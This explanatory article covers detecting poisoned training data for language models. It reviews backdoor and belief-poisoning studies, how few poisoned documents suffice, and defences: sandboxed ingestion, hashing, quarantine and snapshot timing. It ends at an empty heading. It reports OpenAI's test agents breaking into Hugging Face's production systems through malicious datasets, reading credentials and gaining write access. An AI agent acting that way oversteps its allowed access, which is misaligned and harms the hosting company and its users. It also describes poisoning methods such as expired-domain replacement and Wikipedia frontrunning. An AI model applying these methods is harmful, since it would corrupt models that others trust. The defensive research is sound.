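# Screening third-party training data for poisoning: sandboxed ingestion, statistical heuristics and their error rates

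## What data poisoning is and what screening tries to catch

Data poisoning means planting or altering training data so that the model trained on it behaves as an attacker wants. A large language model first learns, during pretraining, to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a pretraining corpus, which is mostly scraped from the web and can run to trillions of tokens. Developers then adjust the model on far smaller fine-tuning sets, typically made up of example questions with good answers. Poisoning is possible because outsiders wrote nearly all of the corpus and often much of the fine-tuning data. Screening means the checks a developer runs on such material before training on it.

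### Who can write to the data

The web crawl is the source most open to outsiders. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, point out that anyone can edit a Wikipedia article, post on Reddit or fill their own website with whatever text they like. Outsiders can also add text to other people's pages through comment sections. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, detected comment sections on 3.4% of the 181,857 pages they scanned from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3, a recent open corpus. Wikipedia supplies 0.067%, so vetting every Wikipedia article would cover only about one document in 1,500.

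Public datasets are collections that someone has gathered and posted for others to download. The maintainers can edit them, and so can anyone whose contributions the maintainers accept. Some contain only web addresses, so a stranger who buys an expired domain on the list can change what the next developer downloads.

Fewer people could have written the text in a purchased collection: the seller, the seller's staff, and the seller's suppliers. But the buyer may have no way to identify them, and a licence to use a text is not evidence of who wrote it.

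Crowdsourced examples come from paid workers, volunteers or users, and they mostly end up in fine-tuning sets. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, note that developers often gather fine-tuning data from outside contractors and that an attacker could pose as one, though they add that the practicality of this is less well studied. These sets are small enough that companies often check them by hand, as Zhang and colleagues observe, which nobody can do for a pretraining corpus. But a single example presumably counts for more in a set of ten thousand than in a set of ten billion, though the experiments below complicate this.

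The UK AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* briefly defines data poisoning as distributing content online to corrupt a model's training data. This definition is too narrow for a developer deciding what to screen, because it leaves out poisoning by contractors and data vendors.

### What the attacker may be after

*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026), a survey of attacks on machine learning, distinguishes poisoning that degrades a model's overall performance from poisoning that plants a backdoor. Zhang and colleagues study a third kind, which aims to shift the model's beliefs or preferences.

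Degradation is the crudest of these. If someone slips thousands of recipes with scrambled steps into a cookery dataset, the resulting model gives worse cooking advice to everybody. Some people do this openly. A campaign called Poison Fountain has urged website owners to feed corrupted text to AI crawlers.

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a rare phrase. For example, a model might answer English questions in English but switch to German when a question contains the words "purple teapot". A user who never types that phrase would not notice the backdoor.

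Poisoning that shifts a model's beliefs needs no trigger, so everyone who asks about the topic gets the slanted answer. Zhang and colleagues' examples include claims that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile and recommendations that always favor one brand of printer over another.

Testing a finished model catches some kinds of poisoning better than others. Ordinary performance tests reveal broad degradation if there is enough of it, but they don't reveal a backdoor. Souly and colleagues found no significant difference between a backdoored model and the clean version on standard benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues found that models poisoned to produce gibberish in response to a trigger were indistinguishable from unpoisoned ones when the trigger was absent. A planted belief will surface only if a tester happens to ask about its subject. This is much of the reason for screening the data as well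 as testing the model.

No text filter can fully screen out belief poisoning, because a satisfied customer and a coordinated campaign could post the same sentence praising a printer. Telling them apart requires knowing who posted the sentence and how many times.

### How much poison it takes

Until recently, researchers measured poison as a percentage of the corpus. Zhang and colleagues trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They tried four attacks. Three were meant to make the model respond to a trigger by producing gibberish, repeating the user's private prompt, or complying with harmful requests, and the fourth was meant to shift the model's beliefs without a trigger. They then used clean data to turn the raw models into chatbots, first through supervised fine-tuning, where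 the model imitates good answers, and then through direct preference optimisation, where it learns to favour the better of two answers.

Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect after safety training, which overwrote only the one meant to make models comply with harmful requests. The attack with the simplest goal, producing gibberish, persisted even when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned. The models were trained on only about 5% of the full corpus, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that some were too weak to learn the more complicated behaviour. The failure of that one attack is therefore weak evidence that more capable models would resist it.

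If an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training data, larger corpora are harder to poison. At 0.1%, for example, an attacker would need a billion tokens of poison for a corpus of a trillion tokens. Souly and colleagues set out to test this assumption in October 2025, in a collaboration between the AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

The researchers trained models from scratch at four sizes: 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. At each size, they trained models on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to make the best use of a fixed computing budget. For the two smaller sizes, they also trained models on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each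 dataset. They ran each of the resulting 24 configurations three times with different random seeds, for 72 models in all.

The planted behaviour was again to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and normal text otherwise. They chose this low-stakes behaviour because they could measure it on a pretrained model without any fine-tuning. The measure was perplexity, which is roughly how badly a language model predicts each token of a text; random tokens score very high. They had the model continue each of 300 held-out passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the two continuations. A gap above 50 meant that the triggered text was visibly incoherent.

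The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, and the gap passed 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not protect it.

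"Near-constant" is the right wording, though. The curves in Anthropic's summary of the work show that with 250 documents, the smallest model picked up the behaviour last and ended with a gap of about 240, against roughly 400 to 500 for the others. With 500 documents, the four curves nearly overlap. If the 250-document runs show a trend with size, it is not towards larger models being more resistant.

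Souly and colleagues repeated the test on a half-trained open model of 6.9 billion parameters, which they taught to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned data between 0.1% and 5%. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen, almost regardless of the share. The same was true of fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, on the language switch, it took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for the backdoor to work more than 80% of the time, whether the whole set held 1,000 examples or 100,000.

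The paper states substantial limits. The experiments did not test whether the backdoors would survive realistic safety training. They covered a narrow set of simple behaviours, and more complex ones may need more poisoned data. Anthropic adds that nobody knows how far the pattern holds as models grow, and that earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors that produce insecure code or bypass safety guardrails than ones that produce gibberish. A 13-billion-parameter model is small by current commercial standards, so extending the result to the largest systems is a guess, though it seems to me the safer guess for a defender.

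### Whether later training cleans it up

The evidence is mixed on whether later training on clean data removes a backdoor, and the answer seems to depend on the behaviour. Souly and colleagues found that further clean pretraining slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Simulated safety training nearly eliminated it in the open model and weakened it considerably in GPT-3.5-Turbo. But the corrective examples were German questions with English answers, so they targeted the planted behaviour. A developer who doesn't know what the backdoor does cannot deliberately write such examples.

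Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over a rival in small models and then fine-tuned them on clean data. About 40% of the effect remained at 65 million parameters, and less than 15% remained at 709 million and above. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), which covers 24 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, reports that larger models learn harmful behaviour from poisoned fine-tuning data more quickly than smaller ones. The two results can both be true, because a larger model can learn quickly from poisoned data and still lose most of what it learned during later clean training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues found that a backdoor planted by poisoning 0.1% of a pretraining corpus survived later clean training in models of up to 4 billion parameters, though they could not test production scale.

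Developers still need to screen the data rather than rely on later training. Anthropic describes poisoning as "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned documents first and the defender can inspect the dataset afterwards. The defender has this advantage only if someone inspects the dataset well enough to catch the poisoned documents.

### How to score a check

Judging whether a check is good enough requires numbers. In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 documents, 20 are poisoned, and the check flags some documents and passes the rest.

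| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Clean | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all documents that are poisoned before any screening, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%. Recall is the share of poisoned documents that the check flags, 18 of 20, or 90%. The false negative rate is the share of poisoned documents that it misses, 2 of 20, or 10%. The false positive rate is the share of clean documents that it flags, 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are poisoned, 18 of 67, or about 27%.

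If 2% of documents are poisoned, nearly three quarters of the documents flagged by a check with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate will be clean, because clean documents far outnumber poisoned ones. Precision falls as poison gets rarer, even when the check itself stays the same, and poison is likely to be much rarer than 2% in a web-scale corpus.

Recall is hard to measure because nobody knows how many poisoned documents a real crawl contains. Researchers instead plant some and count how many the check finds. The resulting figure applies to that kind of poison and may not hold for others. Recall alone also can't establish that a model is safe, because the number of poisoned documents that survive seems to matter more than their share of the data. A check with 60% recall would cut 250 poisoned documents to 100, a number that failed to poison the models in the pretraining runs of Souly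 and colleagues. If there were 2,500 poisoned documents, the same check would leave 1,000.

### The order of the checks

Screening usually starts with the checks that take the least effort. Incoming data first goes into a sandbox, an isolated computing environment whose contents cannot reach credentials, other machines or production data, because a hostile file can harm the computer that opens it before any model trains on it. The data stays there in quarantine, apart from approved training data, until it has passed the remaining checks.

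The developer next checks where the data came from, when someone fetched it, and whether it has changed since. Text filters follow, most of which developers run anyway to remove spam, duplicates and pages in the wrong language. Outlier tests then flag documents whose words or representations (the vectors of numbers a neural network uses to encode them) are unusual for the batch. The last two checks are trial training, in which the developer trains a small model on the batch and watches how it behaves, and model review, in which a language model reads the documents and judges them. Both take far more computation per document than a filter does, so at web scale developers can generally run them only on a sample or on documents that earlier checks found suspicious.

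## Sandboxed ingestion: taking in data without trusting it

Ingestion means downloading outside data, storing it, opening the files and turning them into text that a model can train on. "Sandboxing" this work can mean keeping a hostile file from harming the computers that process it, or keeping unchecked data away from the model. A company can have one protection without the other. It might open every file on an isolated machine but then copy the contents into its training data without checking them. Or it might check new data for weeks before training on it, but do the checking on a server that stores the company's passwords.

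Published advice on poisoning is mostly about protecting the model. OWASP, a non-profit, publishes a list of security risks for developers of language-model applications. Its entry *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* recommends "strict sandboxing to limit model exposure to unverified data sources". It also recommends vetting vendors, recording where data came from and keeping datasets under version control, but each recommendation is only a sentence or two long.

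Government guidance is more detailed. The US National Security Agency wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies ask organisations that use third-party data to make sure it arrives uncompromised and stays that way. Before taking in a dataset, organisations should verify "as much as possible" that it contains nothing malicious or inaccurate. But the agencies call filtering web-scale data "a best-effort endeavor" and prescribe no method for it. They also advise organisations that lack the resources for proper checks not to use web-crawled datasets until some kind of trust infrastructure exists, though few developers could follow this advice and still pretrain a language model.

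The NSA guidance covers tampering in much more depth than data files designed to compromise the computer reading them. An intrusion in July 2026 showed how much damage such a file can do.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face runs a public website where people share AI models and datasets. Its servers open uploaded datasets so that visitors can browse them without downloading anything. AI agents that OpenAI was testing used this service to break into Hugging Face's production systems.

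Many older datasets on Hugging Face came with a loading script, a program that fetches and arranges the data, so anyone who wanted the data had to run a stranger's code. According to the release notes *huggingface/datasets 2.16.0*, the company's data-loading library added a warning about such datasets and would later require users to consent explicitly before the code ran. The library also began loading most of these datasets from copies in Parquet, a table format that holds values and no program. In the forum thread *Dataset repo requires arbitrary Python code execution*, someone replying for the company explained that it had switched off website previews for datasets with scripts because some people were abusing them. Version 4.0 of the library dropped loading scripts.

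Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that a malicious dataset had run code in two ways on a processing worker (a machine that opens uploaded files) during the July intrusion. The company corrected this in a technical timeline on 27 July. According to the summary quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), only one of the two ways ran code. The other only read files, but it still exposed important information.

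The file-reading attack used HDF5, a format for large collections of numerical data. An HDF5 file can keep some of its data in another file on the same computer, which it refers to by name. The uploaded files named files on Hugging Face's worker, which opened them and returned their contents. These included the worker's source code and its environment settings, which held passwords and access tokens. The HDF Group's *HDF5 and the Hugging Face incident* classifies this as a confused deputy problem, in which someone without permission to do something causes a program with that permission to do it for them.

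The uploaded HDF5 files were valid, and the feature they used is documented and has existed since the format's first release. Heber (2026), director of the HDF Group, the organisation behind the format, stresses that the HDF5 software was working as designed. A check that only confirmed the files were well-formed would therefore have passed them.

The attack that ran code used a dataset's configuration, the settings that tell a loader how to read the data. The configuration included a template, and the worker evaluated it in a way that let the uploader's code run. According to the corrected account, neither attack depended on an old-style loading script. Banning scripts is sensible, but it doesn't help with a loader that treats settings as code or a data format whose files can point to data outside themselves.

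According to Elastic, a security software company, Hugging Face's list of permitted web addresses blocked earlier attempts to make the worker contact the cloud provider's internal services. The list covered only remote addresses, so it did not restrict what the worker could read from its own disk.

The agents moved from the worker into several internal clusters. According to Dubach's summary of the company's findings in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, they reached an internal database, service credentials and a few source-code repositories, and obtained write permissions. The company's controls blocked 84 operations against stores of credentials and keys, but the agents still read one object containing 136 keys. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appeared to relate to cybersecurity test problems. They also read operational records of searches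 on the dataset server.

Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models, datasets or Spaces (user applications hosted on the site), and it verified that its published packages and software images were clean. It also found no bulk extraction from the database, and no writes to it from the machines it examined. Dubach notes that these findings have limits. The absence of bulk extraction from the logs that investigators reviewed doesn't prove that no data left, and the agents could have written to places where, as far as anyone can tell, they didn't. The finding about public datasets matters most to a developer who downloads training data from the site, because an intruder with write access to a hosting site could poison datasets that thousands of people already trust.

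Hugging Face closed both paths, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It also put stricter controls on what its clusters will run and improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. The intruders had moved through its clusters over a weekend. Heber adds that the HDF5 fix changed Hugging Face's own processing software, not the HDF5 library. Other services that open strangers' HDF5 files therefore have to make their own changes.

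When Hugging Face investigated the intrusion, it first tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack material. The company switched to an open-weight model on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving its systems. Others who examine hostile data may have their requests blocked too, so a developer who plans to use a language model to read suspicious files should check beforehand whether it will accept them.

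### Fetching the data and keeping the original

Suppose a developer wants to fine-tune a model on 200,000 gardening questions and answers that a stranger posted online as compressed files, and also wants a fresh crawl of gardening websites. OWASP's and the NSA's recommendations, combined with ordinary security practice, suggest a sequence of steps for ingesting both.

A dedicated worker downloads the data. For the posted collection, it can connect only to the site that hosts the files. A crawler has to reach many sites, so its worker refuses to contact any address inside the company's network and checks the address again each time a website redirects it. In both cases the worker can add files to one intake store but can't read anything else there. These restrictions stop a hostile website from using the downloader to reach internal systems. They also make it harder for an attacker who takes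 over the worker to send data out or receive further instructions.

Web pages can be crawled statically or rendered in a browser. A static crawler downloads only a page's source. A rendering crawler opens the page in an automated browser, runs its scripts and saves the text a visitor would see. Some sites show almost nothing until their scripts run, so a static crawler misses a good deal of legitimate text.

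Static crawling is the safer default because it never runs the page's code, which could attack a rendering crawler's browser. It also leaves out text that scripts fetch from other companies' servers, which often includes comment sections, so rendering may let in more poison. If the developer needs rendering, the crawler should open each group of pages in a fresh sandboxed browser and save the page source alongside the rendered text, so that an investigator can see whether a suspicious paragraph was in the page source or came from a script. With either method, a website can recognise the crawler and send it different text from what human visitors get.

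The worker stores whatever it downloads as raw bytes, without opening or cleaning anything, and records a cryptographic hash of each file. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and changing even one character produces a completely different code. If someone alters the gardening files in storage next month, their hashes will no longer match the recorded ones. The developer should keep the recorded hashes somewhere that people who can edit the files cannot edit, since an intruder could otherwise change both. The NSA also recommends digitally signing each dataset at ingestion, so that nobody can replace the record without the signing key.

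Keeping the originals also protects against the developer's own mistakes. If the text extraction program has a bug that drops every second answer, the developer can fix the program and rerun it on the same bytes. If the developer had to download the data again, the files might have changed.

A hash recorded on arrival is no evidence that the data was sound when it arrived. Comparing that hash with one the dataset's maintainers published separately checks whether the download matches what they released.

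### Opening the files

Before opening a compressed file, the developer needs a limit on its unpacked size. Repetitive data compresses so well that a 10-megabyte file can unpack to around 10 gigabytes of repeated characters, and compressed files can contain more compressed files. Without a limit, unpacking can fill the disk or exhaust memory, which stops ingestion of everyone else's data too. The unpacker should count bytes as it writes them and stop at the limit, because the size listed in the file may be false. Caps on nesting depth, number of files and processing time help prevent other ways of exhausting the system's resources.

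The developer unpacks and parses each batch in a disposable sandbox that has no network connection and holds no passwords, keys or access tokens. The sandbox can read the batch and write to a single output folder, and the developer destroys it afterwards. Parsers work out a file's structure, and those for complicated formats have a long history of bugs that let an attacker take control with a malformed file. An attacker who takes control of this sandbox finds no credentials and loses access when it is destroyed. At Hugging Face, by contrast, the worker's environment held secrets, and the intruders used stolen credentials to extend their access. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends the conventional defenses of isolating whatever executes code and giving machine accounts few privileges and short-lived credentials.

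Destroying the sandbox protects the data as well as the company. If a hostile file took over a parser that then processed other people's files, it could poison documents that were clean when they arrived, and those documents would still have a trustworthy source and an intact original. OWASP's *Development-time threats* similarly warns that a malicious data-processing library can reach the training data in the environment where it runs. A developer can catch some of this tampering by parsing a sample of the raw files again on a separate machine and comparing the results.

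A fresh sandbox for every file would be ideal, but it takes too much machine time for large datasets. If starting one takes a second, starting one for each of 3 billion web pages takes about 95 years of machine time. Batches of 10,000 pages cut the total to about three and a half days, but a page that takes over its sandbox can then tamper with up to 9,999 others. Small batches make more sense for unusual formats and unknown suppliers than for ordinary web pages.

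The developer should refuse to open some kinds of files, most clearly loading scripts. The same goes for pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, because a pickle file can contain instructions that run as soon as a program loads it. OWASP warns about malicious pickles in shared models, and the same danger applies to datasets in that format. The supplier can usually send the data as Parquet, CSV or JSON instead. If the gardening collection exists only as a pickle and the developer badly wants it, the developer should convert it in a separate sandbox and trust the output no more than the original file.

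It is harder to decide whether to allow formats like HDF5, because most files in these formats are harmless and many scientific datasets come in no other form. The HDF Group suggests that services opening untrusted files reject references to outside data unless they explicitly need them. An inspection tool should be able to list such references without following them. The group recommends similar controls on links to other files and on plugins, which are extra software that a file can cause the program reading it to load. Heber wants HDF5 to have an explicit untrusted-file profile that denies access to outside resources by default.

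The developer should be just as strict with the settings files that accompany a dataset. The loader can read a few expected fields, such as column names and the language, and reject anything else. It should never evaluate a setting as a formula or template. This loader will fail on some legitimate datasets with elaborate configurations, which somebody will have to rewrite by hand.

After parsing, the sandbox writes the text into a new file in an inert format that only stores values. For the gardening collection, each row might hold a question, an answer, the source address, the download time and the hash of the original file. A simple checker outside the sandbox then confirms that the new file has only these columns, that the text is valid and that no entry is excessively long. From then on, the company's other machines handle only the new file, so they never have to open a file in a format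 that a stranger chose. This matters most for the training cluster, which is expensive and tends to hold valuable credentials.

Whether a format is inert also depends on the program that opens it. A CSV file is plain text, but a spreadsheet program may evaluate formulas inside it when a reviewer opens it. Reviewers need a viewer that only displays text.

### Quarantine, promotion and withdrawal

The converted data goes into quarantine. OWASP recommends separate areas for external data, data engineering and training, each open only to the people who need it. Quarantine works only if the account that runs training jobs cannot read the quarantined files. Labeling the folder is not enough, because an engineer in a hurry will eventually train on it anyway. The developer runs filters and outlier tests on the data in quarantine, does any trial training on it in isolation, and then discards the trial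 model.

Data leaves quarantine through promotion, a recorded decision to approve a particular batch for training. The record lists the hash of the approved files, the checks that ran, their versions and thresholds, what they flagged, and who approved the batch. The system then copies only files that match the recorded hash, so nobody can swap in a different file between approval and copying. The record also prevents a dataset from ending up in the corpus without anyone remembering the decision to include it.

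OWASP recommends that different people write, review and deploy the datasets and instructions that shape a model after pretraining. Otherwise, a contractor who wrote poisoned examples might also approve them. Adding a reviewer takes little extra work for a set as small as the 200,000 gardening questions. The NSA also wants whoever changes a dataset to sign the change, and wants records that no single party can alter undetected.

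Reviewers approving a web crawl mostly judge the checks run on it, because they can read few of the documents themselves. Reading 2,000 documents out of 300 million, for example, covers one in 150,000. The approval record should include that fraction so that nobody later takes "approved" to mean that a person read the data.

Some approved batches will turn out to be bad. For example, the gardening collection's maintainer might announce five months later that someone had broken into the account that posted it. OWASP recommends data version control, which keeps a history of a dataset's changes. Each version of the corpus can be a list of batches with their hashes. To withdraw the gardening collection, the developer issues a new list without it. The developer can then use the old lists to identify which models trained on it, and search for matching text to find copies that entered through other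 sources. Without these lists, the developer might have to rebuild the whole corpus or leave the suspect data in.

Withdrawing data does not change a model that has already been trained on it. The developer can retrain from a version of the model saved before the data was used, which is expensive, or keep training on clean data, which has a mixed record of removing backdoors. This is a good reason to hold a doubtful source back until the next training run if the current one can do without it.

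The NSA guidance is unclear on how much of this history to keep. It recommends append-only storage, in which old entries stay unchanged and every lasting change becomes a new entry. But it also instructs organisations not to store suspicious data, and notes that they may need to delete old material. The most workable reading is that suspicious data must never enter the approved store. A restricted copy elsewhere is useful evidence, because investigators can use it to search for other documents from the same source. If the law requires the developer to destroy a file, they can still keep a record of its origin, hash and reason for removal.

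The NSA also advises that a training run verify the approved database's certificate when it opens the database. If verification fails, the run should abort and a full audit of the database should follow. Halting a large run is expensive, but continuing means training for weeks on data that someone may have altered.

### What passes through a sandbox

All of these steps can work perfectly and still let poisoned data through. If 250 of the gardening answers contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, much like the documents that Souly and colleagues planted in their pretraining experiments, they would download normally. Their hashes would match, because nobody altered them after they arrived. They would contain no code and unpack to a reasonable size, and the converter would copy their text faithfully into Parquet. The answers would be safe to open, but training on them could still give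 the model a backdoor.

In the attack on Hugging Face, by contrast, the datasets were dangerous to the machine that opened them, and whether they could harm a model trained on them was irrelevant. If a developer asks a security team whether a dataset is "safe", the team may correctly answer about one of these risks when the developer needs to know about the other.

Unlike a parsing sandbox, quarantine helps protect the model by giving the developer time to learn of tampering. A website owner may notice and remove a malicious edit, or a dataset's maintainers may announce that an intruder got into their account. But waiting doesn't make a carefully written false answer about fertiliser any easier to detect. To find it, the developer has to investigate who supplied the text and examine what it contains.

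## Checking where data came from and whether it changed

A developer can find out who supplied a file, when, and whether anyone has altered it since, without reading its contents. Most of these checks need few resources, and they work equally well on images and on text in languages nobody on the team speaks. They can also reveal that a file has been replaced, even when the new one looks ordinary to a reviewer.

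In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues studied how an outsider could change datasets that developers already trusted. They found two weaknesses and measured how well several defences would work.

### How a trusted dataset can change

Many image datasets list the web addresses of pictures without including the pictures themselves. LAION-400M, for instance, contains about 400 million captions, each with the address of a picture. Maintainers publish lists because storing the pictures would be expensive and might raise privacy or copyright problems. Every developer who uses such a dataset therefore has to download the pictures and gets whatever the addresses serve at that time. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) points out that the owner of an address can replace or remove the picture, and so can a stranger who buys the domain after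 it expires. Carlini and colleagues call the resulting attack split-view poisoning because the developer receives a different picture from the one the maintainer saw.

In 2022, researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets that list web images. Between 0.29% and 6.48% of the images were on expired domains, and the oldest datasets had the largest shares. At 2023 prices, controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M or of COYO-700M, a similar list of 747 million images, would have cost about $60. For LAION-400M, that is roughly 40,000 images. When the researchers replaced 1,000 images per target in a private copy and trained a model on it, the model misclassified 60% of the targeted pictures.

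These lists of web addresses stay in use for years. The researchers bought some of the expired domains, served only error messages from them, and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) describes a new download of DataComp, another such list, which had worked through 372 million of 941 million entries by early April 2026.

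The other weakness affects Wikipedia. Volunteers revert most vandalism quickly, but developers train on periodic snapshots, which keep any vandalism not yet reverted when an article is copied. An attacker who could predict that moment could make an edit just before it. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning. From past snapshots and reversions, they calculated that malicious edits to 6.5% of English articles could have ended up in a snapshot. The median for the other languages they studied was 8.2%. They add that bans and limits on editing speed would probably keep a real attacker well below these figures.

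### A hash for every item

To defend against replaced images, the maintainer can publish a cryptographic hash of each image next to its address. The developer's software then hashes each download and discards any that don't match. Hashing takes little effort compared with downloading and catches any change, so recall against replaced images is close to perfect.

Websites constantly change images for innocent reasons, such as resizing them, cropping them, saving them in a new format or uploading a sharper version. Carlini and colleagues had the original files of Conceptual Captions 3M, a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million captioned images, and downloaded the images again from the same addresses in 2023. About 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. A developer enforcing the hashes would have rejected the other 1.8 million, or 62% of the images still available, and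 kept a third of the original dataset. The researchers also searched the dataset's larger domains for malicious replacements and found none, so as far as anyone knows, nearly all the rejections would have been false alarms.

A newer dataset should lose less than one that is five years old. The estimate for LAION-400M is rougher because nobody had kept its original files. The researchers instead compared numerical representations of the images and counted an image as modified if the similarity fell below 0.99. By that measure, 175 million images had changed within about five months of the dataset's release, and 183 million within nine. Since the count rose so little between the two later downloads, some of the initial difference may have come from the way the software processed the images.

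Some datasets, including COYO-700M, come with perceptual hashes, which raise fewer false alarms because they are designed to stay the same when an image changes only slightly. But an attacker can craft a replacement that keeps the perceptual hash, so Carlini and colleagues conclude that these hashes would not meaningfully prevent the attack. A developer could still use them to sort the rejects, keeping exact matches and sending near matches for further checks.

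The researchers contacted the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six of the datasets now come with cryptographic hashes of the images. The researchers also added a verification option to img2dataset, the download tool behind about three quarters of the requests they recorded. LAION-400M's maintainers made the hashes optional because, according to the researchers, many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one. Three more large datasets were released without hashes after the paper first came out.

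Published hashes offer no protection if the download software doesn't check them. Two older face datasets had published hashes, although one added them only in a later version. A review of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset found only one per dataset that could verify the hashes, and one of those two did so only if the user ran a separate program.

As with the hashes that a developer records on arrival, a match doesn't mean that the image was clean when it was hashed. COYO-700M took nearly a year to assemble, and on the day of its release 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that anyone could have bought for under $1,000 in total. If someone had replaced those images with poisoned images before the maintainers computed their hashes, every later developer's check would have passed the poisoned images. Hashes added years after a dataset's release have the same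 problem unless someone kept the original files.

### Random and delayed snapshots

Hashes don't help with Wikipedia, because the publisher's hash will match even if the snapshot contains a poisoned article. Carlini and colleagues suggest changing the timing of snapshots instead.

One option is to copy the articles in random order over 24 hours. The attacker then can't predict when an article will be copied, and has to keep a malicious edit in place all day. Editors remove vandalism after 2.5 hours on average, so an edit would be live for only about a tenth of the day, and the researchers estimate that 89.5% of articles would be protected. Randomizing the order takes almost no extra work. But the estimate holds only if the attacker doesn't return with new accounts and repeat the edit, and it uses the average removal time, which is too short for articles that few people watch.

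The other option is to copy an article, wait, and then apply any corrections trusted editors have made since. On English Wikipedia, waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits reverted in time from 50% to 90%, though the snapshot would be a day older. Only trusted editors' corrections should count, since an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to delete good text.

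The researchers measured how long reversions took, so the 90% figure covers only edits that somebody eventually reverted and is not full recall. It omits, for example, a plausible false date that no editor ever notices, and a longer wait wouldn't catch that error. Smaller language editions with fewer moderators are also likely to do worse.

A developer can download a Wikipedia snapshot, quarantine it for a week, and then undo any edit that editors reverted during that week. The developer can do this without waiting for Wikipedia to adopt either idea, because Wikipedia already publishes the time of every edit.

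### Who owns the domain

Registration records often show when a domain last changed hands. A new owner is weak evidence of poisoning, because businesses routinely sell domains, but the evidence is stronger if the content changed too.

Carlini and colleagues used this combination to look for past attacks. In Conceptual Captions, they examined every domain that hosted more than ten images. Comparing images by appearance, they found one domain with both a new owner and changed images. A speculator had bought it and was answering every request with an advertisement. Comparing cryptographic hashes flagged two more domains, but both had kept the same owner after their registration lapsed, and their images had been saved in a new format. For LAION-400M, they checked a few thousand domains with changed images, including the 700 with the most, and none appeared malicious.

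Three false alarms are far easier to deal with than 1.8 million, but the test's recall couldn't be measured because there was no known attack for it to detect.

The test is fast enough to run on a whole dataset. LAION-400M draws on 5.6 million domains, and checking which ones still exist takes about three hours at 500 lookups a second, the limit the researchers set themselves when searching for expired domains. Ownership records take longer to collect, and many hide the owner's name.

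An ownership check misses an attacker who breaks into somebody else's website, because the domain keeps its owner and registration date. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025), a study of phishing, distinguishes these compromised domains from ones that criminals registered for phishing. It cites an earlier tool that identified maliciously registered domains with 95% accuracy from the wording of the name and the time of registration. At that accuracy, the tool would still misjudge about 280,000 of LAION-400M's domains, and it might do worse on ordinary websites because it was built for phishing.

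### Comparing crawls of the same page

Ordinary web text usually has no maintainer's original to compare against. Carlini and colleagues point out that Common Crawl has no trusted reference copy, no curator who could spot malicious edits, and no realistic limit on how much a page may change between visits. The developer can at least compare a page with an earlier crawl of it.

Hashing the whole page source is nearly useless for detecting changes to an article, because advertisements and menus change between visits even when the article doesn't. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026), a study of the web pages that AI search tools cite, extracted the readable text first and hashed only that. Storing one hash per page takes little space, but the developer needs the earlier text to see what changed. The study couldn't hash every source, because some servers blocked its crawler and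 its extraction tool couldn't process PDFs or videos.

Even the readable text changes often. *Look back, look around* (2021) cites an older study that recrawled pages weekly for 11 weeks and found a rate of text change below 10% for .edu pages and almost 30% for .com pages. If those rates still hold, a check that flagged every changed page would flag nearly 30 million of every 100 million .com pages, almost all of them harmless.

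*Look back, look around* also reports that pages tend to change by a similar amount from one week to the next, though this varies a lot between websites. This suggests that a better test would compare each change with the page's usual changes. Another change to a news site's front page means little because the page changes every day. But if a page about pruning roses stayed the same for six years and then gained four paragraphs about a brand of printer, it would be worth checking. Nobody seems to have measured how much poison such a test would catch. It would miss poison added before the first crawl, and it wouldn't work on websites that generate new text for every request, such as the crawler traps whose pages Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, found in Common Crawl.

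### Allowlists and user comments

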